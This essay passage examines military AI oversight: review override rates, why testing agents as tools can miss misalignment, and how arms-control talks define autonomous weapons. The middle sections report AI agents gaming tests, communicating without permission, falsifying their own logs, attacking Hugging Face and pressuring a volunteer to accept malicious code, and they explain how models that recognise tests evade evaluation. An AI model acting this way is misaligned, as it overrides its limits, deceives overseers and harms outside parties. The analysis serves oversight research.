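Armed forces could replace much of this guesswork with data they can already collect. The easiest figure to obtain is the override rate, the share of recommendations that people reject or change, but a low rate can mean either careless reviewers or accurate software. The reviewers in the first example rejected 38 of 1,000 nominations and let 80 wrong targets through. If they had picked 38 at random, the override rate would have been the same, but about 96 wrong targets would have got through. With better software that made only ten mistakes, excellent reviewers might reject just 29 nominations, including nine of the ten wrong ones.

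The time an officer spends on each target is useful mainly as a warning when it is very short. Nobody can compare several sources in 20 seconds, but an officer may spend 20 minutes filling in a form. A log of which images and reports he opened before approving would be better evidence of whether he checked the recommendation.

The most direct test is to compare the error rates before and after review. The army would have to establish which targets were wrong, and it can't rely on complaints, because many mistaken strikes never lead to a complaint that reaches it. A separate team could re-examine a random sample of approved and rejected nominations, with plenty of time and without seeing the software's recommendation.

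Commanders could also slip known errors into the queue in exercises, or in live work with a safeguard that prevents any attack based on them. Airports test baggage screeners similarly, with images of weapons that are not in the bag. If reviewers caught 20 of 100 planted errors, their true catch rate would probably be between 13% and 29%. Planted errors might also keep reviewers alert, which gets harder as software improves. According to a 2016 review cited by Kahn and colleagues, people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate systems than with systems whose accuracy varied.

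Officers can also record their own judgement before they see the software's, a method borrowed from the experiments. The army can then measure how often the advice changes their minds and whether the changes are for better or worse. This takes time, so it suits planned strikes better than defending a ship against missiles.

None of these measures would detect a good option that the software discarded before anyone saw it. War on the Rocks (2026) distinguishes this problem from automation bias, in which the commander sees the alternatives but gives the recommendation too much weight. Davidovic's objection to language-model agents is largely about such hidden choices. To detect them, the separate team would also have to sample the options the software discarded.

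The Pentagon shows little sign of collecting such figures. Washington Technology found little evidence that it monitors how AI affects the people who use it, and the former official suggested that the rush to deploy the tools may be why. An army could publish catch rates and review times without naming targets, and parliaments could ask for these figures before accepting an assurance that humans decide.

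## Whether testing a system as a tool can reveal misaligned aims

Reviewers who check a targeting program's nominations are looking for mistakes, such as a clinic labelled as a command post. A misaligned system can produce a competent plan that serves an aim nobody gave it, which is harder to notice. Armies mostly test software as a tool, by giving it a job and counting how often it succeeds. These tests reveal misalignment if it makes the system fail during testing, but they can miss it if the system has learned to satisfy the test instead of doing the job.

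### Four kinds of failure

A system malfunctions when it fails to do what its makers built it to do. If the Ukrainian reconstruction of the Zaporizhzhia attack is right, the Russian drone malfunctioned when it failed to clear a building on its way to the petrol station.

In misuse, the system works, but a person uses it for a wrongful purpose or outside its limits. The captain would misuse his drones if he sent them over a busy road after the weapons review had restricted them to unpopulated areas.

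A system can also misunderstand an order. Suppose an officer wants the northern road closed to military traffic but tells a planning agent just to close the road, and the agent proposes blowing up the only bridge refugees can use. Once he explains what he meant, the agent produces a suitable plan.

A planning system can remain misaligned even when it has the right order and the right information. If developers rewarded it for confirmed hits during training, an officer can explain that he wants to stop supplies, but its proposals may still favour open ground with good camera coverage, where hits are easy to confirm.

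A strike on a civilian vehicle could result from any of these failures. An investigator can sometimes distinguish a misunderstood order from misalignment by correcting the order and running the task again. But a single better plan is only weak evidence of a misunderstanding, because the system may have learned to satisfy whoever is correcting it.

### What the records would contain

Armies differ in how they classify failures. The table shows what three common kinds of record would probably contain.

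| Failure | Fault report | Acceptance test | Weapons review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malfunction | "Equipment fault" or "software error" | A failed trial | A failure rate, and perhaps a limit on use |
| Misuse | "Operator error", or a disciplinary case | Usually nothing, because testers use the system as intended | Only misuse so common that it counts as expected use |
| Misunderstood order | "Operator error" or "unclear instruction" | A failed trial, if the specification covers that kind of order | Perhaps a condition on training or on the wording of orders |
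| Misalignment | "Software bug" or "unexpected output", or nothing if the plan looked good | A pass, if the test measures what the training rewarded | Part of the failure rate, if the behaviour appears in the trials at all |

None of these records has a natural place for misalignment. In *Rethinking Technological Readiness in the Era of AI Uncertainty*, Browne and Bailey (2025) propose testing for it separately. They point out that an AI model can reach level seven on the Pentagon's nine-point technology readiness scale (a prototype in an operational environment) and still fail on unfamiliar inputs. They would add five separate checks before fielding, including one for alignment. For example, testers would check that a loitering munition respects no-strike zones and ceasefires and does not "creatively" look for targets outside its authority.

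A separate check would at least make somebody responsible for looking for misaligned aims. But a system would probably pass if extensive tests showed that it didn't violate certain constraints, so a system that behaves better in tests than in combat could also pass. Browne and Bailey accept that complete assurance is arguably impossible. They also limit their proposal to AI with a narrow task, where misalignment is least likely to be a problem.

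### How the tool framing hides misalignment

Suppose the army buys the captain's planning agent as a tool for proposing search areas. The army assumes that this is the agent's one fixed function, so the testers score the proposals and do not examine what else the agent does, such as which files it opens or how accurately it describes its own steps.

The army then assumes that the system will behave in use as it did in the trials. For a radar this is reasonable if the targets and the weather are realistic, because a radar works the same way whether or not it is being tested. But a language model responds to the whole text of its task, which may contain signs of an exercise, such as invented place names or unusually tidy intelligence reports. Training may have led the model to behave differently when those signs are present, even if nobody intended it.

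Testers also treat failures as independent. If the agent proposes a bad area in three of 300 trials, they record a failure rate of 1%. But those three may be the only trials in which the best area had poor camera coverage. The agent's failure rate in that situation would then be 100%, and an enemy who learned this could create the situation on purpose.

After the army fields the agent, an officer notices an odd proposal and somebody logs it as a bug. An engineer adds a rule that blocks such proposals, the agent passes a repeat test, and the army closes the bug report. The agent still tends to favour easily confirmed hits, which may next affect which munition it recommends or how it reports results.

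All of this would be sensible for a gearbox. Engineers can inspect it and replace worn parts because it doesn't learn from being inspected.

### What happens to the 300 trials

If 300 independent, realistic trials all succeed, the failure rate is below about 1%, with 95% confidence. But if an agent recognises 90% of the trials as tests and always behaves well in those, only about 30 trials show how it behaves in use, and the upper limit on the failure rate rises to about 10%. In 1,000 real tasks, the army could then face up to about 100 failures instead of ten.

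More generally, let *r* be the share of tests that the agent recognises and *p* its failure rate when it does not recognise a test. The chance of 300 trials without a failure is (1 − (1 − *r*)*p*)³⁰⁰. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives an upper limit of *p* ≈ 0.0099/(1 − *r*). If the agent recognises half the tests, the limit is about 2%. If it recognises 99% of them, the limit is about 99%, so the trials show almost nothing. At 90% recognition, the army would need about 3,000 trials to bring the limit back to about 1%. If the agent recognises every test, no number of trials is enough.

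A shared cause of failure similarly weakens the evidence from testing. Suppose the army runs the 300 trials over ten days, and some condition causes either every copy of the software or none to fail on a given day. The army then has ten independent observations, not 300. Ten days without a failure let the army conclude only that fewer than about 26% of days are bad, and on a bad day every copy in the field fails.

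A test can also make a model look worse than it is, because a model that treats an exercise as unreal may do things in it that it would not do in a real operation. This behavior should still concern an army, since the model might mistake a real operation for an exercise and do the same things there.

### How often models notice tests

Testers have measured one part of this problem, which is whether models recognise that they are being tested. Late in 2025, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and a preview version of Claude Opus 4.5 could tell tests for sabotage from records of real use when prompted to do so. Later figures come from OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra, a safety report on the model that the company released in September 2026. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, looked at the reasoning Astra wrote before acting. Astra mentioned that it was being evaluated in 41.1%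 of samples, compared with 27.7% for the older GPT-5.5 at the same reasoning setting. At Astra's highest setting, the figure was 50.6%.

Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour it found were not substantial evidence about the model's alignment, partly because of this awareness and partly because it had only three days to run the tests. Transformer, a publication that covers AI policy, reports a related concern that Astra might be pretending to behave well to pass OpenAI's alignment tests. The system card also says that Astra tends to write shorter and less informative reasoning than GPT-5.6 Sol, so these counts may miss cases where it noticed a test but did not mention it in its reasoning.

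These percentages cannot simply replace *r* in the formula, because they measure how often the model mentioned a test, not how often it behaved differently as a result. The tests were also not military, and military tests might be easier or harder to recognise.

Rare misbehaviour is easy to miss even if the model never notices it is being tested. In one of Apollo's simulated research tasks, Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs. At that rate, a test of 300 independent runs would show no falsification about 60% of the time. GPT-5.6 Sol, Astra's predecessor, falsified labels in 36 of 100 runs, which even a short test would have revealed.

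### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, during a test of their hacking skills. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work on its own problem in isolation. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, and the research organisation Redwood Research investigated at OpenAI's offices. According to *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), about 1,200 agents found a way to communicate, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and organised joint projects. About 700 of them joined the attack.

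Many of these agents had tasks that were impossible to complete, because the people who built the test had not realised that some of its problems had no solution. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any of the company's models. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another during the attack.

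Most agents had already obtained the expected answer by cheating, but they wrote that the scoring program would also check how they had found it. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked. OpenAI's version of the scoring program had no such check, so the attack did not improve their scores.

The agents in the attack worked effectively towards a passing score by means that nobody had authorised, so this was not simply a malfunction. A misunderstood order does not explain it well either, because agents joined although they had written that the attack went beyond their task, while some others refused for that reason. OpenAI describes the agents' actions as misaligned and identifies four patterns: cheating for reward, persistence on seemingly impossible tasks, unauthorised communication, and agents adopting goals from one another.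 It found that cheating and unauthorised communication had become more common during a training run that contributed to the main model involved.

OpenAI's staff had seen the problem earlier but described it in other terms. In late May, one team noticed agents communicating and reaching the internet without permission. On 4 July, heavy agent activity caused an outage in a shared software service, and the next day the company opened a security incident. Staff closed a known weakness and rebuilt the service, which deleted the agents' messages. The hacking tests then resumed, and by 8 July the agents were exchanging messages again. The terms "outage" and "security incident" were accurate, but they led staff to repair the service without dealing with the agents' behaviour. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed several such signs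 or failed to act on them.

The incident also shows why it matters whether failures are independent. One agent gave work to hundreds of others, and in a random sample of 30 agents, nine had received assignments that originated with it. Counting the 700 attackers as 700 separate failures would therefore be a mistake.

Fault reports could also be unreliable. The agents looked for ways to falsify the records of their own actions, and Wijk and colleagues found small falsifications in about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated. An army that uses an agent's logs to investigate a strike should therefore keep a separate record that the agent cannot change.

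The investigation was limited because the three researchers spent only six days at OpenAI and had to use AI systems, which they describe as often unreliable, to read much of the material. The agents' written reasoning may also leave out some of what caused their actions. Still, two organisations with different interests agree that the attack happened and that it grew out of attempts to cheat the test.

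### AISI's findings

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had a similar experience later that month. Its *Incident Report* (2026) describes 122 runs of a hacking exercise with seven models. In ten runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations on the internet. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

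In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used fake identities to pressure a volunteer to accept it. The volunteer refused. AISI found no resulting harm, but says several cases came close to causing it.

AISI cautions that it had deliberately given the agents internet access, switched off some of the developers' safeguards, and not specifically told the agents to leave outsiders alone. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led agents to conclude that they could not succeed within the rules. But agents also broke out of their task in runs where they had everything they needed to solve it properly. AISI does not know how far the agents treated the exercise as fiction.

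The ten failures were also not independent, because most of the actions belonged to one sustained effort by a single agent, which left accounts and material that later agents found and used. A failure rate of ten in 122, or about 8%, would poorly predict what the same models would do elsewhere.

A later AISI experiment with Astra helps distinguish misunderstood orders from misalignment. The institute set difficult hacking challenges in a fully simulated environment. Astra attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions did not mention whether the internet was off limits, and in two of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly. Most of the attacks therefore depended on unclear instructions, but clearer ones did not eliminate the behaviour. According to OpenAI's system card, Astra often considered the limits of its task in its reasoning before exceeding them.

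The same model did better in other tests. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says that Astra stays within its authorised scope better than GPT-5.6 Sol and received about half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that AISI found Astra more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to carry out unauthorised attacks in simulation. Both results may be right, because routine coding and a very difficult hacking problem put different pressures on a model. An army that wants an agent for offensive cyber operations should give more weight to AISI's result.

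All of this evidence comes from civilian companies and testers, and most of it from training or tests with weakened safeguards. None of it shows a fielded military system pursuing an aim its users did not set.

### Tests that look for misalignment

Some tests do reveal misaligned aims. In September 2026 OpenAI shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after internal tests. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor, sometimes misreported what it had done, and tended to go beyond its authorised task without asking. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within scope and how it reported its work to users.

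According to Mint, Jain also said that developers want a model that keeps trying when a task becomes difficult, but that a more persistent model may also be readier to do things it has no permission to do. An acceptance test that counted only completed tasks would reward persistence and might have favored the model that OpenAI shelved. OpenAI has not said publicly how often the model failed, so outsiders cannot judge how close the decision was.

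Misbehaviour in a test is therefore much more informative than good behaviour. If an agent misreports its work during a test, the army learns something important. But an agent that reports accurately may have recognised the test, or may misbehave too rarely for the test to show it.

An army could learn more from its trials by including tasks that no honest method can complete and checking whether the agent stops and says so. It could also mix trials with real work, as long as nobody acts on the trial results, so that the agent has less evidence that it is being tested. After an incident, investigators would have to ask more than which part failed. The Decoder, a news site that covers AI, lists questions that METR wants such inquiries to answer, including whether the agent tried to deceive people, whether copies worked together, and whether particular training runs reinforced the behaviour.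 METR thinks a full inquiry could take weeks or months, which is a long time to keep a system out of use during a war.

Monitoring a system in use can catch problems that tests miss, if it is fast enough. On 20 September, another OpenAI model reached a public chatbot during training, although it was supposed to be offline. Mint reports that monitoring raised an alert after 15 minutes and that the run stopped about two and a half hours later. That delay may be acceptable in a laboratory, but the captain's drones would have landed or exploded long before it ended.

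### What the sceptics say

Some sceptics doubt that models have goals at all, and treat "goal" as a loose word for behaviour that training has made likely. Adrien Carreira, who helped to write Hugging Face's report on the attack, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". OpenAI likewise said that its models had acted to solve the problem they had been set, without malicious intent. The security writer Bruce Schneier avoids the language of misalignment. In *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges* (2026), he calls such conduct "genie behavior", which suggests a wish granted in a way the wisher did not want.

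This is a fair correction to stories about rebellious machines, but it changes little for an army. A tendency to break out of a task when it is hard is dangerous whether or not we call it a goal. Calling it a goal is useful if that helps to predict behaviour in new situations. Someone who knew the OpenAI agents were working towards a passing score could have predicted that they would try to deceive the scorer, which a list of software faults would not have suggested. For the captain's drone, talking about goals adds nothing, because engineers can predict its behaviour at least as well from its classification errors.

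Software can also do great damage without having any aims. CNAS cites NotPetya, a Russian computer worm that spread beyond its Ukrainian targets in 2017 and caused $10 billion in damage. Armies that worried only about AI scheming could neglect such failures of containment, which are better documented. CNAS takes both risks seriously and calls AI scheming a new kind of insider threat, though its examples of scheming come from tests.

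Another objection is that talk of agents excuses people. "The agents attacked Hugging Face" leaves out that OpenAI gave them impossible tasks, ran the test without its usual monitoring and did not act on earlier warnings. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have caught the relevant activity more than a day before the breach. A general whose planning agent chose a bad target might likewise blame the agent's "aims" for his own failure to check its work. In Kneer and Stuart's fertiliser experiment, participants seemed to blame people less when the machine was more sophisticated, which gives this worry some support.

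However, calling a failure misalignment can also point to the people responsible. Calling it an "outage" directed attention to a storage service, while the later diagnosis directed it to OpenAI's own training. A developer who knows that a model tends to exceed its task would find it hard to call the next incident unforeseeable. The sceptics are right that reports should name who trained the model, who set the task and who left the safeguards off, but reports can do this and still describe the model's tendency accurately.

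Sceptics can also point out that armies would not field a model in the condition in which OpenAI and AISI tested it. OpenAI found that the instructions and controls it uses for customers could reduce its models' tendency to break into infrastructure more than a hundredfold. This is a strong reason not to apply the rates from these tests to military use. But an army may ask for a version with fewer restrictions, as the Pentagon did with Claude. Even a hundredfold reduction may leave substantial risk. If an agent misbehaved in 10% of hard tasks without the controls and 0.1% with them, an army that gave it 10,000 such tasks would still expect about ten incidents.

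### Which systems each argument covers

The sceptics are most convincing about narrow targeting software. The image classifier in the captain's drone turns a picture into a label and a confidence score. It cannot plan, store records or contact other drones unless engineers give it those abilities. It may have learned the wrong feature, like the Soviet dogs that went by the smell of fuel, but varied and realistic trials can reveal that. It may also perform differently in the field because the test range looks different, but this is an ordinary testing problem. The same is true of terminal guidance and most missile defences.

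Programs that rank targets by a fixed method fall in between. They have little scope to deceive anyone, but training can still optimize them for something, such as confirmed hits, that is a poor substitute for what the commander wants. Testers can check for this by comparing the ranking with the military result as well as with the score the developers used.

The argument about misalignment applies mainly to agents built on language models. Davidovic contrasts them with older systems, whose developers had to set goals in advance, such as raising an alert when something crosses a perimeter. An agent told to maintain air superiority over a sector might set itself smaller goals for surveillance, identification and interception, and change their order as aircraft appear. With each of those choices, the agent could pursue something the commander did not intend, and few of them would appear in an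 acceptance test.

The evidence applies most directly to agents for offensive cyber operations, because OpenAI and AISI observed the behaviour in hacking tasks. It applies less directly to planning agents. They share the language models, the long tasks and the access to other software, but an officer who reads the plan before anyone carries it out can stop some failures. An agent that only drafts after-action reports could do less direct harm, although the misreporting that OpenAI found in GPT-6.1 Astra would matter a great deal in that role.

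Armies are also starting to connect the two kinds of system. The Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026 calls for agents "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". Davidovic describes a $100 million prize from the Defense Innovation Unit for software that would let commanders direct autonomous vehicles in plain language. She thinks language-model agents are the obvious way to build it. The vehicles might be simple enough to test as tools, but the agent directing them would not be. The captain's system already has this structure, so 300 good trials of each drone would not show whether the agent chose the road for a sound reason.

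## How states and campaigners use these framings in arms-control talks

A treaty on autonomous weapons needs one description of everything it covers, and that description determines much of what the treaty will do. Diplomats therefore have less freedom than engineers, who can test the captain's drones in one way and his planning agent in another.

Crootof observes that supporters and opponents of a ban on autonomous weapons both switch between treating these systems as weapons and treating them as combatants. Supporters warn that killer robots will be unable to follow the rules on attacks, answer for war crimes or show mercy, as people expect soldiers to do. They then argue that states can ban these systems as they have banned other weapons, such as blinding lasers. Opponents describe autonomous systems as precise weapons that a commander can use lawfully, then add that machines could be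 more humane than soldiers because they do not get tired or bored or want revenge. Crootof admits in a footnote that she switched analogies herself in an earlier article.

Speakers can sometimes switch between framings without contradicting themselves. A campaigner can argue that attacks require human judgement, that a machine cannot supply it, and that states should therefore ban the machine as a weapon. This argument fails only if it depends on the robot itself breaking the law, because legal duties fall on people. Opponents of a ban can also fairly compare a drone's error rate with a tired soldier's. But a drone that makes fewer mistakes is a better weapon, while calling it "humane" suggests that it spares people out of concern for them.

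### "Killer robots"

In November 2012 Human Rights Watch and a Harvard law clinic published *Losing Humanity: The Case Against Killer Robots*, two days before the Pentagon issued the first version of its directive on autonomy in weapons. *Losing Humanity* mixes the two framings in its definitions, which divide weapons into three kinds by how closely a human supervises them and then define each kind as a robot. Crootof quotes the report's warning that "emotionless robotic warriors" would be more likely to harm civilians and obey repressive rulers. The recommendations, by contrast, treat the machines as weapons. Human Rights Watch called for a treaty banning their development, production and use, and for reviews of the technology from the start of its development.

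The warning that autonomous weapons would help repressive rulers does not depend on picturing them as robot warriors, because any weapon that replaces soldiers who might refuse an order makes repression easier.

A coalition of campaign groups launched the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots in London in April 2013. Its name, since shortened to Stop Killer Robots, suggests a machine with a body that kills on its own initiative. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) points out that the term may bring a robot soldier to mind, although a weapon's autonomy depends on what it does. Paul Scharre wrote in a 2017 post, which Crootof quotes, that some people imagine "a Roomba w/ a gun" and others imagine Terminators. A diplomat who imagines a Terminator may think a ban would not require any army to give up a weapon it has, while one who imagines the missile defences on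 a warship will think a ban is out of the question.

In Geneva, the Stop Killer Robots coalition uses drier language than its name. It urged states to keep "a broad characterisation of autonomous weapons systems" so that the talks would cover the whole problem (Stop Killer Robots, 2025). Its policy is also less sweeping than its name. It wants to ban only the systems that target people or that humans cannot meaningfully control, and to restrict the rest.

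### Whether framing moves public opinion

Public opinion matters to campaigners for legal as well as political reasons. The Martens clause, which first appeared in a treaty in 1899, protects people in cases that no treaty covers. It invokes the principles of humanity and "the dictates of the public conscience". Human Rights Watch argues that autonomous weapons are contrary to this clause, partly because so many people find them repugnant.

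In a survey that Ipsos carried out for the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots in December 2018, 61% of respondents across 26 countries opposed the use of autonomous weapons in war. The question described systems that select and attack targets without human intervention and did not use the term "killer robots", so the majority did not depend on the name.

Science fiction may have some influence on public opinion about autonomous weapons. In a 2018 survey experiment, Kevin Young and Charli Carpenter found that Americans who had watched more films about frightening armed AI were more opposed to these weapons, and that a reminder of such films strengthened the link. The researchers could randomly assign the reminder but not viewing habits, so people who already distrusted machines may have chosen to watch those films.

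Facts about the military situation also change people's minds. Michael Horowitz reported in 2016 that Americans became more willing to develop autonomous weapons when they read that other countries or armed groups were doing so, and more willing to use them when this would protect American troops. Ondřej Rosendorf, Michal Smetana and Marek Vranka later found that Americans' attitudes depended heavily on whether they thought the machines made more mistakes than human-operated weapons, but found only limited evidence that concern for the victims' dignity mattered.

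None of these experiments described the same machine as a weapon to some participants and as a soldier to others, so the effect of the framing is still uncertain. The results suggest that a government could weaken public opposition by pointing to enemy drones and good test results, without arguing about what to call the machines. They also make public conscience a weak basis for a legal ban, since it seems to vary with what people believe about their enemies.

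### The guiding principles of 2019

In 2019, the parties to the CCW adopted eleven guiding principles on autonomous weapons. Most fit the weapon view. International humanitarian law applies fully to autonomous weapons, for instance, and states must consider whether international law would prohibit a new weapon. Two principles bear directly on the comparison with soldiers. Humans must keep responsibility for decisions on the use of weapons "since accountability cannot be transferred to machines", and states should not anthropomorphise the technology when they make policy.

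The rule on accountability has few opponents. When it reappeared in the expert group's draft in 2026, Stop Killer Robots welcomed it in its *Statement on Box V* (2026) and added that real accountability requires meaningful human control. American lawyers can accept it too, because their manual already states that only persons have duties under the law of war. The rule is easy to accept because, although it stops the captain from blaming the drone for the three deaths, it does not determine whether he, the developers or the state should answer for them.

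Governments disagree about whether existing law is enough to govern AI in warfare. Robert in den Bosch, the Dutch ambassador who chaired the expert group, described the disagreement in a Reuters report carried by ThePrint. The United States and Russia argue that it is enough. Other governments want new rules because existing law puts obligations on states and individuals, not on machines, and so may leave gaps when a machine goes wrong.

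The principle against anthropomorphism mainly helps governments that want to develop these weapons. It makes the phrase "killer robot" sound like a mistake, and it weakens the objections that a machine cannot show mercy or stand trial, since nobody expects a missile to do either. The discussion then returns to existing weapons law, which these governments consider sufficient. Campaigners can also use the principle against anyone who promises machines more humane than soldiers, and against an army that excuses a strike by claiming that the system decided.

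People who worry about misalignment could weaken their case by speaking of an AI's aims. If a delegate warned that a planning agent might pursue aims nobody gave it, another could accuse him of treating software as a person and try to close the subject. The first delegate would do better to describe the agent's behaviour.

### Definitions and what they cover

Governments also choose a framing when they define an autonomous weapon. The table applies several definitions to the captain's drones, which circle over an approved area and attack vehicles of a set type. In the table, ICRC stands for the International Committee of the Red Cross.

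| Definition | Systems that count | The captain's drones |
|---|---|---|
| China, 2018 and 2022 | Lethal weapons that no human controls during the task, that nobody can stop, that kill regardless of conditions and targets, and that learn and extend their abilities beyond human expectations | Not covered, because they attack only one type of vehicle |
| Britain, 2011 | Systems that understand higher-level intent and can choose a course of action without depending on human oversight | Not covered, because they only match images to a type of vehicle |
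| France, 2016 | Weapons with no human supervision and no link to the military chain of command | Probably not covered, because the captain limits the area and the targets |
| United States, since 2012 | Weapons that, once activated, select and engage targets without further action by an operator | Covered |
| ICRC | Weapons that select targets and apply force to them without human intervention | Covered |

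China's 2022 paper used five criteria to separate unacceptable autonomous weapons from acceptable ones. If a weapon has to meet all five, almost no weapon is unacceptable, because few generals would want one that kills regardless of its target and that they cannot stop. China could therefore support a ban on unacceptable weapons without giving up any drones. The criterion of self-directed evolution comes closest to what worries AI researchers, but it covers learning in the field, so it would miss a planning agent that acquired a misaligned aim in training and learned nothing afterwards.

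The British test describes a good staff officer better than it describes a weapon. In 2018 a House of Lords committee criticised it for differing from the definitions most other governments used, and British officials have since spoken of "context-appropriate human involvement" instead. A system that could meet the test seemed like science fiction in 2011 but seems less so now. The captain gives his planning agent a purpose, and the agent compares ways to achieve it. If he let it launch the drones without his approval, the agent and drones together might meet the test.

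French officials treated full autonomy as something that did not yet exist. Florence Parly, then armed forces minister, promised in 2019 that the Terminator would not march in the Bastille Day parade. Her ministry's ethics committee made a more useful distinction in 2021, rejecting fully autonomous weapons, which could change their own rules for attacking targets, but accepting partially autonomous ones that stay within limits set by a commander. France could therefore oppose killer robots while continuing to develop drones much like the captain's.

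The American and ICRC definitions are similar but serve different purposes. The Pentagon uses its definition to decide which weapons need approval from senior officials. The ICRC wants a treaty to ban some of the weapons its definition covers. Its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) proposes prohibiting systems that people trigger by their presence, or whose target profile represents people. It would limit the targets of other systems to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, radars and warships.

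The captain's drones would escape the ICRC's ban because they search for vehicles, although the drivers die too. The restriction would be a bigger problem for him because, while an army truck is arguably military by nature, a commercial lorry full of ammunition is a lawful target only because of how the enemy is using it. The ICRC gives the example of a civilian bus that carries soldiers temporarily and then returns to civilian use. A drone that recognises the bus cannot detect which passengers are on board. The "Terminator" drones in Ukraine, if they worked as their maker described, would fall under the ban because they attacked soldiers as well as a truck.

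### The text of September 2026

Experts have met to discuss lethal autonomous weapons under the CCW since 2014, and a formal group has met since it was created in 2016, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. The group's latest mandate was to formulate elements of an instrument by consensus, and it left open whether the instrument would be binding. The document list of UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, shows that In den Bosch circulated a draft report in July 2026 and a revised one on 3 September. The group adopted the final version the next day, in a meeting that ran past midnight.

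Under paragraph 25, weapons and other technology "operating together" count as a lethal autonomous weapon system if they can find, choose and attack a target with deadly results while the human operator does nothing. Like the ICRC and the United States, the group chose a functional test, which does not require the machine to understand intent or evolve.

Shortly before the adoption, In den Bosch said the group understood this wording to refer to a system's capability, not its designers' purpose, according to an automatic transcript from the United Nations. The group had considered but not adopted tests based on purpose or primary function. An army therefore could not take a drone that can attack out of the category by saying that it is mainly for reconnaissance.

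He also explained an exception for a "specific group of targets", which resembles the American category of semi-autonomous weapons. It applies if the people planning or carrying out the attack have picked out the group themselves, such as a particular formation, but not if they name only a class of targets and leave the system to determine which objects belong to it. The exception might have applied if the captain had picked out one convoy and sent the drones after it. Instead, he sent them to look for any supply truck in the area, so his drones count as autonomous.

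The rest of the document is weaker than its drafts. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) reports that states including Russia and the United States insisted on changes to widely supported provisions. The final version drops references to design and development, ethical considerations, and predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. It also narrows the scope from all international law to international humanitarian law. In August the ICRC had asked states to keep the requirements of predictability and reliability.

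A commander can judge a shell by its blast and accuracy, but with trained software he also needs to know whether it will behave in combat as it did in tests. The deleted terms dealt with that difference, and without them the document comes closer to treating the captain's drones as ordinary munitions. It still requires that users can understand a weapon's anticipated effects in different circumstances, according to In den Bosch's later summary in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, and requires "control and human judgement" to ensure compliance with the law.

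States disagree on what "context-appropriate human judgment and control" requires. In earlier talks, the United States had called it a new term and not a legal requirement, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*. Türkiye joined the consensus in September but stated for the record that the references to control and judgement created no new legal standard and did not require constant human control over a weapon. It also opposed using the group's work as the basis for a binding treaty.

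### What a weapons treaty leaves out

A treaty based on paragraph 25 would cover a drone that finds its own target. Because the test is capability, it would also cover a drone with an approval button that its crew could switch off. It would probably not cover a program that recommends targets to an officer, because the program does not engage them itself and the officer's approval counts as human intervention, even if it takes 20 seconds. Lavender, Gospel and Maven would therefore fall outside the treaty when a human approves each strike and a pilot or gun crew carries it out.

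The boundary is less clear if the software works with autonomous weapons. In *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026), the legal scholar Aurel Sari compares the phrase "operating together" with earlier drafts that required components to be functionally integrated. A military weather station that helps a missile battery, for example, is not functionally integrated with it, because the battery can fire without the station. The new phrase might describe a looser network in which one sensor finds a possible target, a program confirms it and the nearest weapon attacks. The components in that network could change from one attack to the next.

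In den Bosch said that the new wording means the same as the old. Sari doubts this and warns that, read literally, the characterisation might cover a component merely because it can contribute to an autonomous attack. A state might then have to review the component under Article 36, although it is neither a weapon nor a means of warfare by itself.

The captain's planning agent chose the area in which the drones looked for trucks, so on Sari's literal reading it may be part of the weapon system. On the old wording it probably would not be, because the drones can search any area a human gives them. If the same agent sent a piloted aircraft to the same road, a treaty on autonomous weapons would not cover it, even if the agent had ignored the same report of refugees. The approach makes sense for rules about machines that attack without approval, but less sense for problems that begin when software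 filters the evidence.

States have addressed decision-support software in non-binding agreements. In 2023 the United States launched a political declaration on the responsible military use of AI, which covers this software as well as weapons. It calls for well-defined uses, testing throughout a system's life, and the ability to deactivate systems that behave in unintended ways. The declaration comes closer to addressing misalignment than most of the debate in Geneva, but each government judges its own compliance.

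An instrument limited to international humanitarian law would also leave out some uses of autonomous weapons themselves. The ICRC warns that police forces, criminals or armed groups might acquire weapons designed to attack people. Human rights law permits police to use lethal force only when it is absolutely necessary, as a last resort, and a drone programmed to attack a type of person could hardly determine when that is the case.

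### From "negotiate" to "develop"

Support for a treaty grew quickly before the November conference. In September 2025 Brazil spoke for 42 countries that considered the draft elements a sufficient basis for negotiations, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). A year later Human Rights Watch counted 76 supporters of negotiations, including 70 of the convention's 128 parties. During the conference Stop Killer Robots raised its own count in *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*.

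The largest figure comes from the First Committee, the UN General Assembly's disarmament committee. In October 2026 it approved a resolution that the ICRC, according to Anews, describes as a call by 163 states to negotiate an instrument. The resolution is not binding, and "an instrument" need not mean a treaty. The gap between 163 and 98 suggests that many governments want rules but have not committed to binding ones. Under the CCW, even a large majority could not have decided the matter, because the parties act by consensus.

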